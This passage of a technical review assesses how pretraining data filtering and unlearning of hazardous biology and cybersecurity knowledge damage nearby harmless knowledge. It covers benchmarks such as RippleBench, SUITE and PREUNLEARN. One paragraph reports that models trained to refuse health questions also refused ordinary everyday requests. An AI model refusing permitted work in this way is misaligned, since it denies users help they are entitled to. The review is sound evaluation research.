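Loss responds to the probability of every token, so it picks up much smaller changes. Those changes can matter. Loss tends to fall with training compute *C* as a power law:

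$$L \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

A filtered model whose loss is *r* times the baseline's is therefore as good as a baseline trained with $r^{-1/\alpha}$ of the compute. If α were 0.05, a 1% rise in biology loss would be equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. Rathi and Radford use this kind of conversion for medicine. For the largest model, replacing medical tokens was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The same units would suit collateral damage because they let a reader compare a loss on biology with one on philosophy.

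Loss also has weaknesses. It averages over tokens, so forgetting a few facts barely changes it. It depends on style as well, so a filter that removes many research papers could raise the loss on bioRxiv just because the model has read less academic prose. Rathi and Radford cleaned their test texts with the same labelling method that supplied the labels for training their token filter. If that method mistook a biology passage for medicine, the passage could disappear from both the training data and the test, so the biology loss probably understates the damage at the boundary between biology and medicine.

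### Health questions counted as content to forget

Rathi and Radford defined medicine as knowledge that could be useful in a clinic, including human physiology, virology and immunology as well as diagnoses and treatments. Their free-response test of medicine was HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that ordinary people commonly search for, and they counted worse answers as success.

A judge model rated answers from token-filtered models at least ten times less correct than those from the unfiltered baseline. The baseline's answer to how adults get botulism was contaminated food, while one token-filtered model's answer was bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models described a cold in terms of low temperatures. The models' answers rarely indicated a lack of knowledge.

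This was the purpose of the experiment, so it isn't a flaw in the method. But a developer who filtered out a whole field to block a small dangerous part of it would do the same to patients, and the tests of retained abilities would not show it. The test for free-response answers was Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions from which Rathi and Radford had removed the medical questions. In a single training run, filtering lowered the Alpaca ratings very slightly.

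Rathi and Radford found a different problem on Alpaca after training the models to refuse health questions. The document-filtered model refused Alpaca requests almost as often as health questions, but the token-filtered models did not. The problem was milder when they trained models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. A developer who tested the filter and the refusal training separately could miss this damage.

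### The benchmarks behind *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues chose a narrower target, the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio. WMDP-Bio is the biosecurity part of Li and colleagues' hazardous-knowledge test. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, in a long main phase and a short final phase with more scientific text.

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 terms, a list that includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". It removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. The weak filter used the same rule in the main phase. In the final phase, it removed only the flagged documents that a classifier also labeled risky, about 5% of the total. They replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier had not labeled risky, which kept the share of scientific text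 about the same.

They used five measures to check that other abilities had survived:

- MMLU without its four subjects closest to the target (high-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics)
- MMLU's high-school and college biology questions
- PIQA, on common sense about physical objects
- LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage
- HellaSwag, in which it picks a plausible continuation of an everyday scene

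Only the second measure tests legitimate biology, and only at an introductory level. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of it because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. The omission is reasonable in a test of knowledge the filter should preserve, but it means no measure of retained ability covered harmless virology. They accordingly limit their conclusion to abilities outside biology, where they found no apparent net loss.

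The table gives scores as percentages. The WMDP-Bio scores cover only questions that models could not guess from the answer options alone, and the MMLU scores cover all subjects.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Strong | 35.37 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
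| Weak | 33.99 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |

The weak filter appears to have improved the model by 1.8 points on average, but nearly all of this comes from LAMBADA. That score seems sensitive to details of training, since it also rose by 8 to 10 points when O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models further on multiple-choice questions. A gain this large could cancel out a real loss on biology questions in the average. With the strong filter, the MMLU score fell by 1.7 points, but this may be chance, since only one model was trained with each filter. It would help to know which subjects fell, because even the version of MMLU without biology averages clinical knowledge, anatomy and professional medicine with subjects such as law and philosophy.

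### How much harmless biology the blocklist caught

The accuracy figures for the blocklist suggest that biology needed closer testing. On one labelled collection, the list caught 98.0% of the target documents, and 58.3% of everything it flagged was a target. The collection held about 9,780 targets and 12,880 harmless documents, most of them general biology papers or rewritten versions of such papers. The false positive rate must therefore have been about

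$$\frac{0.980 \times 9{,}780 \times (1/0.583 - 1)}{12{,}880} \approx 53\%$$

The blocklist flagged around half of these harmless documents, but only 8.4% of all ordinary web pages. It was the only filter used in the main training phase for both filtered models in the table.

Even the weak filter removed a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, and a news story about oil prices during the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues say their filters probably have high false positive rates and warn that removing so much text could change models in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

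Another of their experiments suggests a partial remedy. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with the abstract of a relevant paper. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model answered these well. A vaccine researcher could therefore recover some of the lost help by giving the model the right papers, although an attacker could do the same.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

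A filter must keep or remove each document, and mistakes in either direction do harm. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as that subject updates only the reserved part. They switch off the reserved part when the model trains on text confidently labelled as something else. Text with an uncertain label updates the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

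Shilov and colleagues applied this to biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared the method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They measured retained knowledge by loss and reported general knowledge separately from subjects adjacent to biology. At any given loss on the adjacent subjects, their method removed more biology knowledge than either filter.

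That comparison holds retained quality equal, but not compute. The method made learning general knowledge 6% less efficient, so a developer with a fixed compute budget would get a slightly worse model. In a smaller experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, English loss was also higher than with ordinary filtering. Shilov and colleagues checked that the rise in biology loss was spread over many tokens rather than caused by a few extreme ones. The same check on chemistry or medicine would show whether a small average rise there comes from severe damage to a few topics.

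Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each a removable module, so that a company could switch on virology only for approved users. They measured retained ability by loss on a core mixture of educational web pages, code and research papers, and on whichever of the four fields stayed switched on. They processed the general papers in the same way as the specialist ones, so that differences would reflect subject matter rather than format. This deals with one weakness of the bioRxiv test. However, the four fields are far apart and the core mixture is broad, so a drop in ability confined to immunology, for example, would hardly show.

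*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering by training the model to get worse at medical text. It measures retained knowledge by downstream tasks and by loss on held-out text of the kind the model was meant to keep. Held-out text from a filtered corpus can mislead testers because it excludes the pages that the filter removed by mistake.

### Models of proteins and genomes

Some biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of prose, and developers have filtered this training data by excluding viruses. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans. Such predictions are useful for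 vaccine research as well as for making a virus more dangerous. Evo 2's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, but there is no unfiltered copy of the model, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed to this result.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained matched models from a different family, ESM-2, on protein data with or without viral proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues measured retained ability by loss on 3,000 non-viral proteins, mutation predictions for 186 non-viral datasets, and predictions of which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

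Their claim of no damage is unusually well supported because they ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a chosen margin in either direction. For non-viral loss, they ruled out any average change larger than 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and the observed changes were at most 0.008 nats. Mutation predictions for non-viral proteins improved with model size by almost the same amount with and without the filter. Contact predictions got slightly better in the two largest filtered models, perhaps because non-viral proteins made up more of their training data.

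Filtering made the models less useful for virology research. The researchers treated all viral proteins as content to forget, whether or not the virus was dangerous. In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering lowered the average correlation for 31 viral mutation datasets by 0.124. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 for the influenza family. Most of the rise in loss was in proteins from human viruses that the researchers had not classed as pathogens of concern.

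A narrower filter would spare more of that research. In the 650-million-parameter models, damage was mostly limited to the virus families that the filter excluded. Excluding only human-infecting viruses removed 0.11% of the data and raised average viral loss by 0.102 nats, while excluding all viruses and their close relatives removed 4.8% and raised it by 0.161 nats.

Some of those close relatives are non-viral proteins, the nearest equivalent here to biology preprints in a test of medical filtering. A random sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins may contain few of them, so the sample's average could miss a loss in this group. Virologists with the removed sequences and some technical skill could restore most of the lost performance for under $80 of computing time, which limits both the harm to them and the protection that filtering provides.

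### From small models to frontier models

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering affects the removed domain more as models grow. Roland and colleagues, who trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, found that the gap on retained material stayed small, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for non-viral proteins. This is encouraging for users whose interests are far from the removed domain.

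The evidence is less encouraging for people who work on subjects close to the filtered one. Larger models learn more from the text that remains, which should help them retain adjacent subjects. But a larger unfiltered model also learns more from the text that the filter would have removed, so the gap between the two models can widen. For viral mutations, the second effect was larger, and the drop in correlation grew from 0.068 at 650 million parameters to 0.124 at 3 billion. A language model's loss of harmless virology could also grow with size if that knowledge depends on the same documents as dangerous virology.

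Small models also can't lose abilities they never had. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 20 points above chance on MMLU. Rathi and Radford found their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for the multiple-choice tests to be informative. A frontier model may help a virologist work out why an experiment failed, but none of these studies could detect the loss of such an ability.

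The choice of medicine as a stand-in also matters, because its large specialised vocabulary helps a classifier separate it from the rest of biology. Work on making a virus more transmissible shares most of its vocabulary with work on stopping one, so a filter aimed at the first will probably make more mistakes near the boundary. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that it is hard to filter knowledge with both good and bad uses. They also labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they trained, an advantage that shrinks for a developer training the most capable model available.

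Evidence from frontier developers could settle some of this, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the developers who had mentioned filtering dangerous content and found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged success. A developer could provide better evidence without training a second frontier model. It could train matched pairs of small models at several sizes, with and without its real filter, and check whether the loss on neighbouring subjects grows or shrinks as the models get larger.

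## Unlearning tests graded by distance

The hard part of testing an unlearned model is choosing what to score. The forget set is a finite list, such as a collection of papers on dangerous viruses, but the model should keep everything else it knows. Nobody can list all of that knowledge, so every retain set is a sample of it.

The choice of sample affects training as well as testing. A model trained on the forget and retain sets has to generalise to all content that is in neither set. Suppose the target is the 1986 Challenger disaster, and the word "Challenger" appears only in the forget set. The model can satisfy both sets by treating the word itself as a sign of forbidden material. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, conclude that the retain set in effect defines what the model forgets.

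Recent tests sort retained content by its distance from the target. If damage fades steadily with distance, a tester can measure it on a few topics at each distance and estimate the loss on the rest. These estimates are reliable only if damage does fade this way, which some of the tests also check.

### RMU's losses by subject

MMLU already allows a rough version of this test, because some of its 57 subjects are close to biological weapons and hacking. In later versions of their paper, Li and colleagues replaced CUT with RMU. RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text become large and point in a fixed random direction, which makes them hard for later layers to use. Like CUT, RMU uses Wikitext as its retain set.

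The table shows the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, in percent, before and after RMU removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

| MMLU subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | −1.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | −4.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | −26.5 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | −1.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | −20.0 |

The model's virology score fell to the level of guessing, from 87 correct answers out of 166 to 43. In computer security, it answered 20 fewer of the 100 questions correctly. These two subjects make up less than 2% of the exam but account for nearly half of the overall one-point loss. The drop in college biology is only seven questions out of 144, which could be chance.

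Li and colleagues write in their abstract that RMU maintains "general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science". That is roughly true of the two college subjects. But a reader who saw only the abstract, or their web summary, which describes MMLU accuracy after CUT as "nearly untouched", would not expect the model to answer a virology student's questions at random.

The same problem occurred when Li and colleagues applied CUT to a larger model, Yi-34B. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, but accuracy on computer security fell from 84% to 46% and on college computer science from 67% to 52%.

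They also used CUT to remove ordinary school subjects. Unlearning international and professional law lowered Zephyr's accuracy in jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning physics lowered its accuracy in maths only from 34.6% to 33.5%, but maths accuracy started only about ten points above chance, so it had little room to fall.

These results suggest that damage is worst near the target, but MMLU's subjects are too few and too broad to show how far it spreads. Many researchers don't break MMLU results down by subject at all. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports MMLU accuracy as a single average.

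### A thousand neighbours for each topic

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built a much finer scale of distance from the same hazardous biology. They had a language model name the topic of each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 closest articles in English Wikipedia. The language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, 352,961 different questions in total.

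An embedding model supplies the distances. It converts each article into a vector, and articles with similar content should get similar vectors. For a target *c*, the damage at distance *x* is the average loss of accuracy over all topics *c′* at that distance:

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}(c')-\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}(c')\big]$$

Plotting *R* against *x* gives a curve instead of a single score. For influenza B, the ten closest articles include some on other flu viruses. Rhinoviruses rank between 50th and 100th, herd immunity ranks between 250th and 500th, and articles beyond the 500th, such as lists of films, are unrelated to the target.

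Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight did the most damage near the target, but they differed in how quickly accuracy recovered with distance from it. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly. With GradDiff, which raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, accuracy stayed well below the original at every distance. Earlier work had tested the same eight methods on MMLU and reported little loss.

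The damage at long distances is probably overstated, because a question can count as far from one target and close to another. The average question appears at nearly eight different distances. An article might be 600th on the list for anthrax and third for influenza. If unlearning influenza makes the model forget that article, the loss also counts as damage 600 steps from anthrax. Rinberg and colleagues mention the alternative of giving each article only its smallest distance to any target, but they kept the duplicates for simplicity.

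The answer key is also unbalanced, with C correct for 44.1% of the questions and A for 10.2%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect the curves, because both models see the same questions. But a model that unlearning has left unable to read the questions might pick the same letter every time. It would score 44% by always picking C and 10% by always picking A, so the measured damage could differ by 34 points between two equally broken models. Shuffling the options would fix this.

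The models also did much better on questions about the target topics' closest neighbours than on WMDP-Bio. Rinberg and colleagues infer that unlearning mostly suppresses the exact test items. This seems doubtful for RMU, which Li and colleagues designed to train on research papers rather than the test questions. A simpler explanation is that questions written from an encyclopedia article are easier than those written by biosecurity experts.

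### The Challenger disaster

Peleg and colleagues created SUITE, a smaller test that controls more closely what each question has in common with the target. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to forget, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.

The retained questions are of four types.

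- Semantic questions come in 16 tiers. Tier 0 is about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers move to related subjects, such as the Columbia disaster, and then to other accidents and space missions.
- Same-form questions copy the phrasing of a forget question but ask about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
- Same-word questions reuse a word from the forget set in another sense. One asks for the depth of Challenger Deep, a part of the ocean floor.
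- General-knowledge questions are unrelated to the target, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

The second and third types test a kind of closeness that a measure of meaning would miss. A model trained to stop answering "how many seconds after" questions about space shuttles might also stop answering a similarly worded question about Usain Bolt, even though the topics are unrelated.

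The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 3B on simple data in the style of an earlier benchmark. The data contained direct questions about the disaster that the model should forget and questions about related topics that it should remember. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly after this training. The last column gives the percentage of the 25 target facts that the model still revealed in response to at least one question, so lower is better. NPO trains the model to avoid its old answers to the forget questions, while JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains it to refuse.

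| Model | General knowledge | Same form | Same word | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Target facts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 100 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 96 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 16 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 4 |

NPO is the clearest example of why a general test is not enough. The model's general knowledge score fell from 86% to 85%, a difference of one question in 100. Its score on tiers 1 to 5 fell from 36.0% to 20.8%, a loss of about two fifths of what it had known about nearby topics. These percentages fit 45 correct answers out of 125 before and 26 after, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. The tier 0 result is less reliable because that tier seems to have only 25 questions, of which the original model got 11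 right.

The loss also brought little protection. NPO had suppressed the answers to most direct questions about the disaster, but the model could usually still identify the event when a question supplied the fact. RMU did worse on this measure. The RMU model could no longer answer any tier-0 question that the original could, and all 25 target facts were still recoverable.

Same-word questions show that RMU had learned to react to every capitalised "Challenger" and to ignore "challenger" in lower case. When asked which letter is the first to repeat in "Challenger", it output "Answer" several times. A test that measured distance by meaning alone would place that question far from a space disaster and so predict no damage.

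The older benchmark's method would have missed all of this because it tests retention on the same questions used as the retain set. By that measure, NPO's score rose from 27.7 to 76.5 because the model had been trained on the answers, which is also why the TruthfulQA scores rose after unlearning.

### Repairing the training data

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE's own training questions, which include all four types of retained content and more ways of asking about the target. They kept the test questions separate and held back tiers 11 to 15 to see whether protection would extend to topics absent from training.

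GradDiff's average score on retained questions was 23.8 with the simple data and 45.2 with the new data, compared with 51.1 for the original model. With the new data, it also removed more of the target facts, leaving 4% instead of 16%. Much of the damage that looked like a flaw in the method came from a retain set that contained too little information about what to keep.

With the new data, NPO forgot the target much better, with 12% of the facts left instead of 96%, but its retained score stayed at about 40. RMU's retained score rose from 46.9 to 49.8, but every target fact was still recoverable.

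This may explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite, that RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set. RMU acts on internal activations, which are presumably similar for two questions that mention the shuttle. The forget term then pushes those activations one way while the retain term holds them in place. So whether close retain examples help seems to depend on the method, and a developer should test both close and distant ones.

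The figures for the Challenger disaster somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers also used that topic to tune each method's settings. Their results from unlearning all four topics one after another are a better guide. GradDiff's MMLU score fell from 58.0 to 57.2, and its average retained score fell from 53.2 to 47.4. But its tier 0 score fell from 44.0 to 17.3, so even with good training data, there was heavy damage to the knowledge closest to the target. JensUn++'s tier 0 score fell only to 38.7. On the held-back tiers, GradDiff lost 10.2 points and JensUn++ lost 2.6, so the protection partly carried over to topics left out of training.

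Some of this may be due to how the methods train the model on the retain questions. GradDiff and NPO train it to give correct answers, while JensUn++ trains it to keep the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, even where that model was uncertain or wrong. In the experiments with simple data, methods that preserved the original probabilities generally did less damage.

### One hundred forget sets

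SUITE covers only four topics, and its results might be specific to those topics. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, tested a much wider range of targets. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters by their embeddings and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, using three methods on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

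They measured the damage in three layers: the forget set, other passages from the same cluster, and passages from the other nine clusters. For each layer, they divided perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. In one setting, they also wrote a multiple-choice quiz from the passages to check whether the model had lost any answers. The table shows the results for Llama under gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly.

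| Layer | Perplexity ratio | Quiz accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 2.9 |

Damage faded with distance but did not disappear, and the order was the same for all three methods on both models. When perplexity rose fivefold, quiz accuracy on the material the model was supposed to forget fell only 9.3 points, from 61.4% to 52.1%, which is still far above guessing. The quiz also showed hardly any difference between the same subject and other subjects.

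Gradient ascent is a harsh method with no retain set to limit the damage, so these ratios are close to a worst case. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did less collateral damage but also forgot less, raising perplexity on the forget set by 5% to 65%.

To compare methods that forget by different amounts, Su and colleagues define a damage ratio. For a forget set *f* and an evaluation set *e*,

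$$\rho=\frac{L'_e-L_e}{L'_f-L_f}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) before unlearning and $L'$ is its loss afterwards. The ratio is therefore the rise in loss on the evaluation text as a share of the rise on the forget text. A value of 0 means that the unlearning was perfectly selective, 1 means that the evaluation text suffered as much as the target, and anything above 1 means that it suffered more.

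The formula gives about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects when applied to the averages in the table. Using lost quiz answers instead of perplexity gives 0.39 and 0.31. Perplexity may therefore exaggerate how much knowledge is lost outside the target, perhaps because gradient ascent also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. This reading is tentative because it rests on only one quiz and one combination of model and method.

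Unlike a plain retained score, the ratio holds the amount of forgetting constant. It becomes unreliable when a method forgets very little, because a small error in the denominator then changes ρ a lot. For example, if perplexity rises by 3% on the evaluation text and 5% on the forget text, ρ is 0.61. If the rise on the forget text were 4% instead, ρ would be 0.75.

### Predicting damage in advance

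Su and colleagues also tried to predict ρ before any unlearning. Their predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of text, such as length, vocabulary and the distance between their average embeddings. They trained it on nine of the ten subjects, checked it by leaving out one of those nine at a time, and tested it on the tenth.

They tried three kinds of predictor in each of the six combinations of model and method. The kind that did best in the first check explained between 50% and 87% of the variation in ρ on the tenth subject. The predictors are useful for deciding what to test, but this result comes from a single held-out subject, and NPO's damage was harder to predict than UNDIAL's.

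The paper's rank correlations between predicted and actual damage are harder to interpret. For UNDIAL, the text reports 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A separate comparison reports 0.59 for Llama under what the paper describes as the same procedure. At 0.59, the predictor would still be better than choosing test material at random.

That comparison also isolates the effect of distance. A predictor given only the relationship between the two sets' average embeddings achieved rank correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. The full predictor scored 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. Distance therefore predicts fairly well where damage will occur, but other features, such as length and vocabulary, improved the predictions considerably for gradient ascent and NPO. This fits SUITE's finding that shared words and phrasing can spread damage to distant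 topics.

Training the predictor requires many unlearning runs with the same model and method. That could be worthwhile for a company that handles a stream of deletion requests, but a developer who unlearns hazardous biology once would save no work. The developer could still use embedding distance, which takes almost no compute, to choose which subjects to test most heavily.

### Limits of the distance tests

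Most of these experiments used small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters in SUITE and 7 or 8 billion in PreUnlearn. Rinberg and colleagues found nearly identical damage curves for ELM on four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, which suggests the pattern doesn't depend much on size within that range. Frontier models are much larger and connect facts in ways that small models cannot.

Historical facts are also easier to separate from each other than hazardous knowledge is from the harmless knowledge around it. A model can lose the date of the Challenger disaster and keep the date of the shuttle's first flight, because neither depends on the other. But making a virus more transmissible draws on general virology, and Rinberg and colleagues note that a model may be able to rebuild a removed ability from harmless pieces. If so, removing the ability completely would mean removing some of those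 pieces too, so some of the knowledge lost closest to the target may be intended. Results on historical events therefore probably make selective unlearning look easier than it would be for biological weapons.

RippleBench starts from hazardous biology, but its questions cover facts in Wikipedia articles. Like the tests of models trained on filtered data, it cannot detect a loss of practical skills such as troubleshooting a failed experiment.

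Distance depends on who or what measures it. In SUITE, Gemini 3 Pro drew up the tiers and people checked them. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead prompt the model about to undergo unlearning for related topics, since its associations may matter more than another model's. In RippleBench, the embeddings sometimes confuse different meanings of a word. The article closest to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange is about a music album of the same name, and the sixth closest is about blood oranges.

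The same rank can also mean different distances for different topics. The 400th article on the list for influenza may still be closely related, because Wikipedia has so many articles on viruses, while the list for a sparsely covered topic can move off the subject after 50. When Rinberg and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two articles was closer to a topic, the workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time if one article was in the top ten and the other was far down the list. When both were far down, agreement was no better than chance. These rankings therefore support little more precision than a few broad distance bands.

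A distance scale leads testers to look where they already expect damage, so finding losses on topics that look unrelated to the target may require an automated search.

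## Automated searches for lost knowledge

Instead of choosing test topics in advance, a tester can have a program write harmless questions, put them to the altered model and use its answers to decide what to ask next. Ko and colleagues, who ran the Zephyr-7B test in the opening example, built a search of this kind. They call the failures it looks for "knowledge holes", and a prompt has to meet four conditions to count as one:

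1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

The fourth condition is meant to separate collateral damage from intended forgetting, but it is stricter than a user would want. RMU's forget set consists of research papers whose content is mostly harmless. If one of those papers defines COVID-19, the question "What is COVID-19?" doesn't count as a hole, even if the model now answers it with nonsense. The condition removed most of the candidate questions for RMU, so the results leave out many losses that a biology student would notice.

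### Keyword prompts and searched prompts

In the first stage, which doesn't involve the unlearned model, a language model picks keywords from each forget-set passage and writes a safe question about each one. A passage on pipe bombs, for example, might lead to a question about how pipes are used in plumbing. For RMU, Ko and colleagues took five keywords from each of 200 biology passages, which gave 1,000 questions. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any answerable from the passages, leaving 105.

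The second stage is the search. A small language model, Llama 2 7B, rewrites seed questions into new ones. The seeds come from both the forget set and the retain set, so that the search starts close to known damage but also explores other topics. The unlearned model answers each new question *q* with a response *r*, and a judge model gives the pair a score *J*. An invalid question scores 0 and a valid question that gets gibberish in reply scores 10. Everything else falls in between, with higher scores for worse answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the question writer π to maximise

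$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(q,r)+\lambda_{1}N_{\text{wording}}(q)+\lambda_{2}N_{\text{meaning}}(q)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda_{3}H(\pi)$$

The two *N* terms reward questions that differ from earlier ones in wording or meaning. Without them, the writer could find one question that the model fails on and keep repeating it. The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term penalises the writer for diverging too far from a reference version of itself, and the entropy *H* rewards variety in what it writes.

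Ko and colleagues kept every question that scored 10 during the search, 1,627 of them for RMU. The same filter as before cut these to 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75.

The score *J* depends only on the unlearned model's answer, so the search doesn't reward questions that the original model answers well. This did no harm for RMU, where the original model averaged 7.7 out of 10 on the surviving questions. For the other three methods, the original model averaged only about 6 on the surviving questions, compared with 7.3 on the keyword questions. One of the surviving questions for these methods asks the model what makes it feel most alive, which is a poor test of lost knowledge. Rewarding the difference between the two models' scores would fix this.

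### Results for four unlearning methods

The other three methods removed answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons from a different model, Mistral 7B. LLMU and GAKL train the model to predict the harmful answers badly, and NPOGD is a version of NPO. In the table, MMLU and TruthfulQA scores are percentages, and the last two columns are average grades out of 10.

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Keyword prompts | Searched prompts |
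|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 56.0 → 60.7 | 7.261 → 3.453 | 5.883 → 1.129 |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 56.0 → 58.1 | 7.261 → 2.255 | 6.103 → 1.126 |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 56.0 → 57.5 | 7.261 → 3.658 | 6.217 → 1.187 |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 55.3 → 55.3 | 7.848 → 4.495 | 7.747 → 1.040 |

RMU hadn't used TruthfulQA as its retain set, and its TruthfulQA score didn't change. This fits the earlier explanation that the other three methods scored higher because they trained on the test, although the models and forget sets also differ. A developer who reported only TruthfulQA would have concluded that LLMU, which halved the grades on keyword prompts, had improved the model.

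The RMU model averaged 4.495 on the keyword prompts, but it got the lowest possible grade, 1, on 48 of the 105 (45.7%). Its answers to the other 57 must therefore have averaged about 7.4, close to the original model's 7.8. So RMU seems to have left the answers to about half of these prompts almost unchanged and severely degraded the rest. This fits the earlier finding that RMU reacts to particular words. LLMU's damage was more even, since its answers graded above 1 still averaged only 5.0.

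The prompts found by searching also show which topics each method damages. For RMU, the prompts stayed close to virology, such as questions about the limits of the World Health Organization's flu surveillance or how cholera bacteria survive in the environment. For the other three methods, they spread to cooking, folklore and entertainment, where a test built around drugs and weapons would have missed the damage. All three of those models failed when asked for the best way to lose weight, and the LLMU model replied with a remark about the smell of freedom and sugarcane in Cuba.

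### What the 98.7% figure means

The unlearned RMU model got a grade of 1 on 74 of the 75 prompts found by the search (98.7%). Ko and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had failed on during the search, so a rate close to 100% was almost guaranteed and doesn't estimate how often the model would fail on users' questions. The rate mainly shows that the answers still counted as failures when the judge graded them under its ordinary ten-point rubric.

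The failure rate for users also depends on how often they ask such questions. The search found questions with a failure probability near 1, but it didn't measure their share of traffic. The keyword prompts are a better guide because nobody chose them for failing. Their 45.7% failure rate, based on 105 prompts, has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%. If one message in 1,000 on a chat service resembled these prompts, about 0.05% of all messages would fail for this reason, but nearly half of a virology student's messages might.

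The 98.7% figure does prove that holes exist. After RMU, the model produces gibberish in response to at least 74 harmless questions, while the original model got no grades of 1 on the same set. This refutes any claim that unlearning caused no loss outside its target, whatever the MMLU score. A search therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-group damage.

However, the floor is a poor measure of how *much* damage there is. Ko and colleagues also ran the search on earlier versions of the LLMU model, saved partway through unlearning:

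| Training step | Harmful answers remaining | Keyword prompts | Searched prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.155 | 1.712 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.012 | 1.270 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.447 | 1.134 | 5.08 |

At step 400, the model had lost almost nothing on the keyword prompts, but the search found questions that the model answered terribly. A thorough search can probably find some failures in any 7-billion-parameter model, even an unaltered one. Running the same search on the original model would show how many of the failures are due to unlearning.

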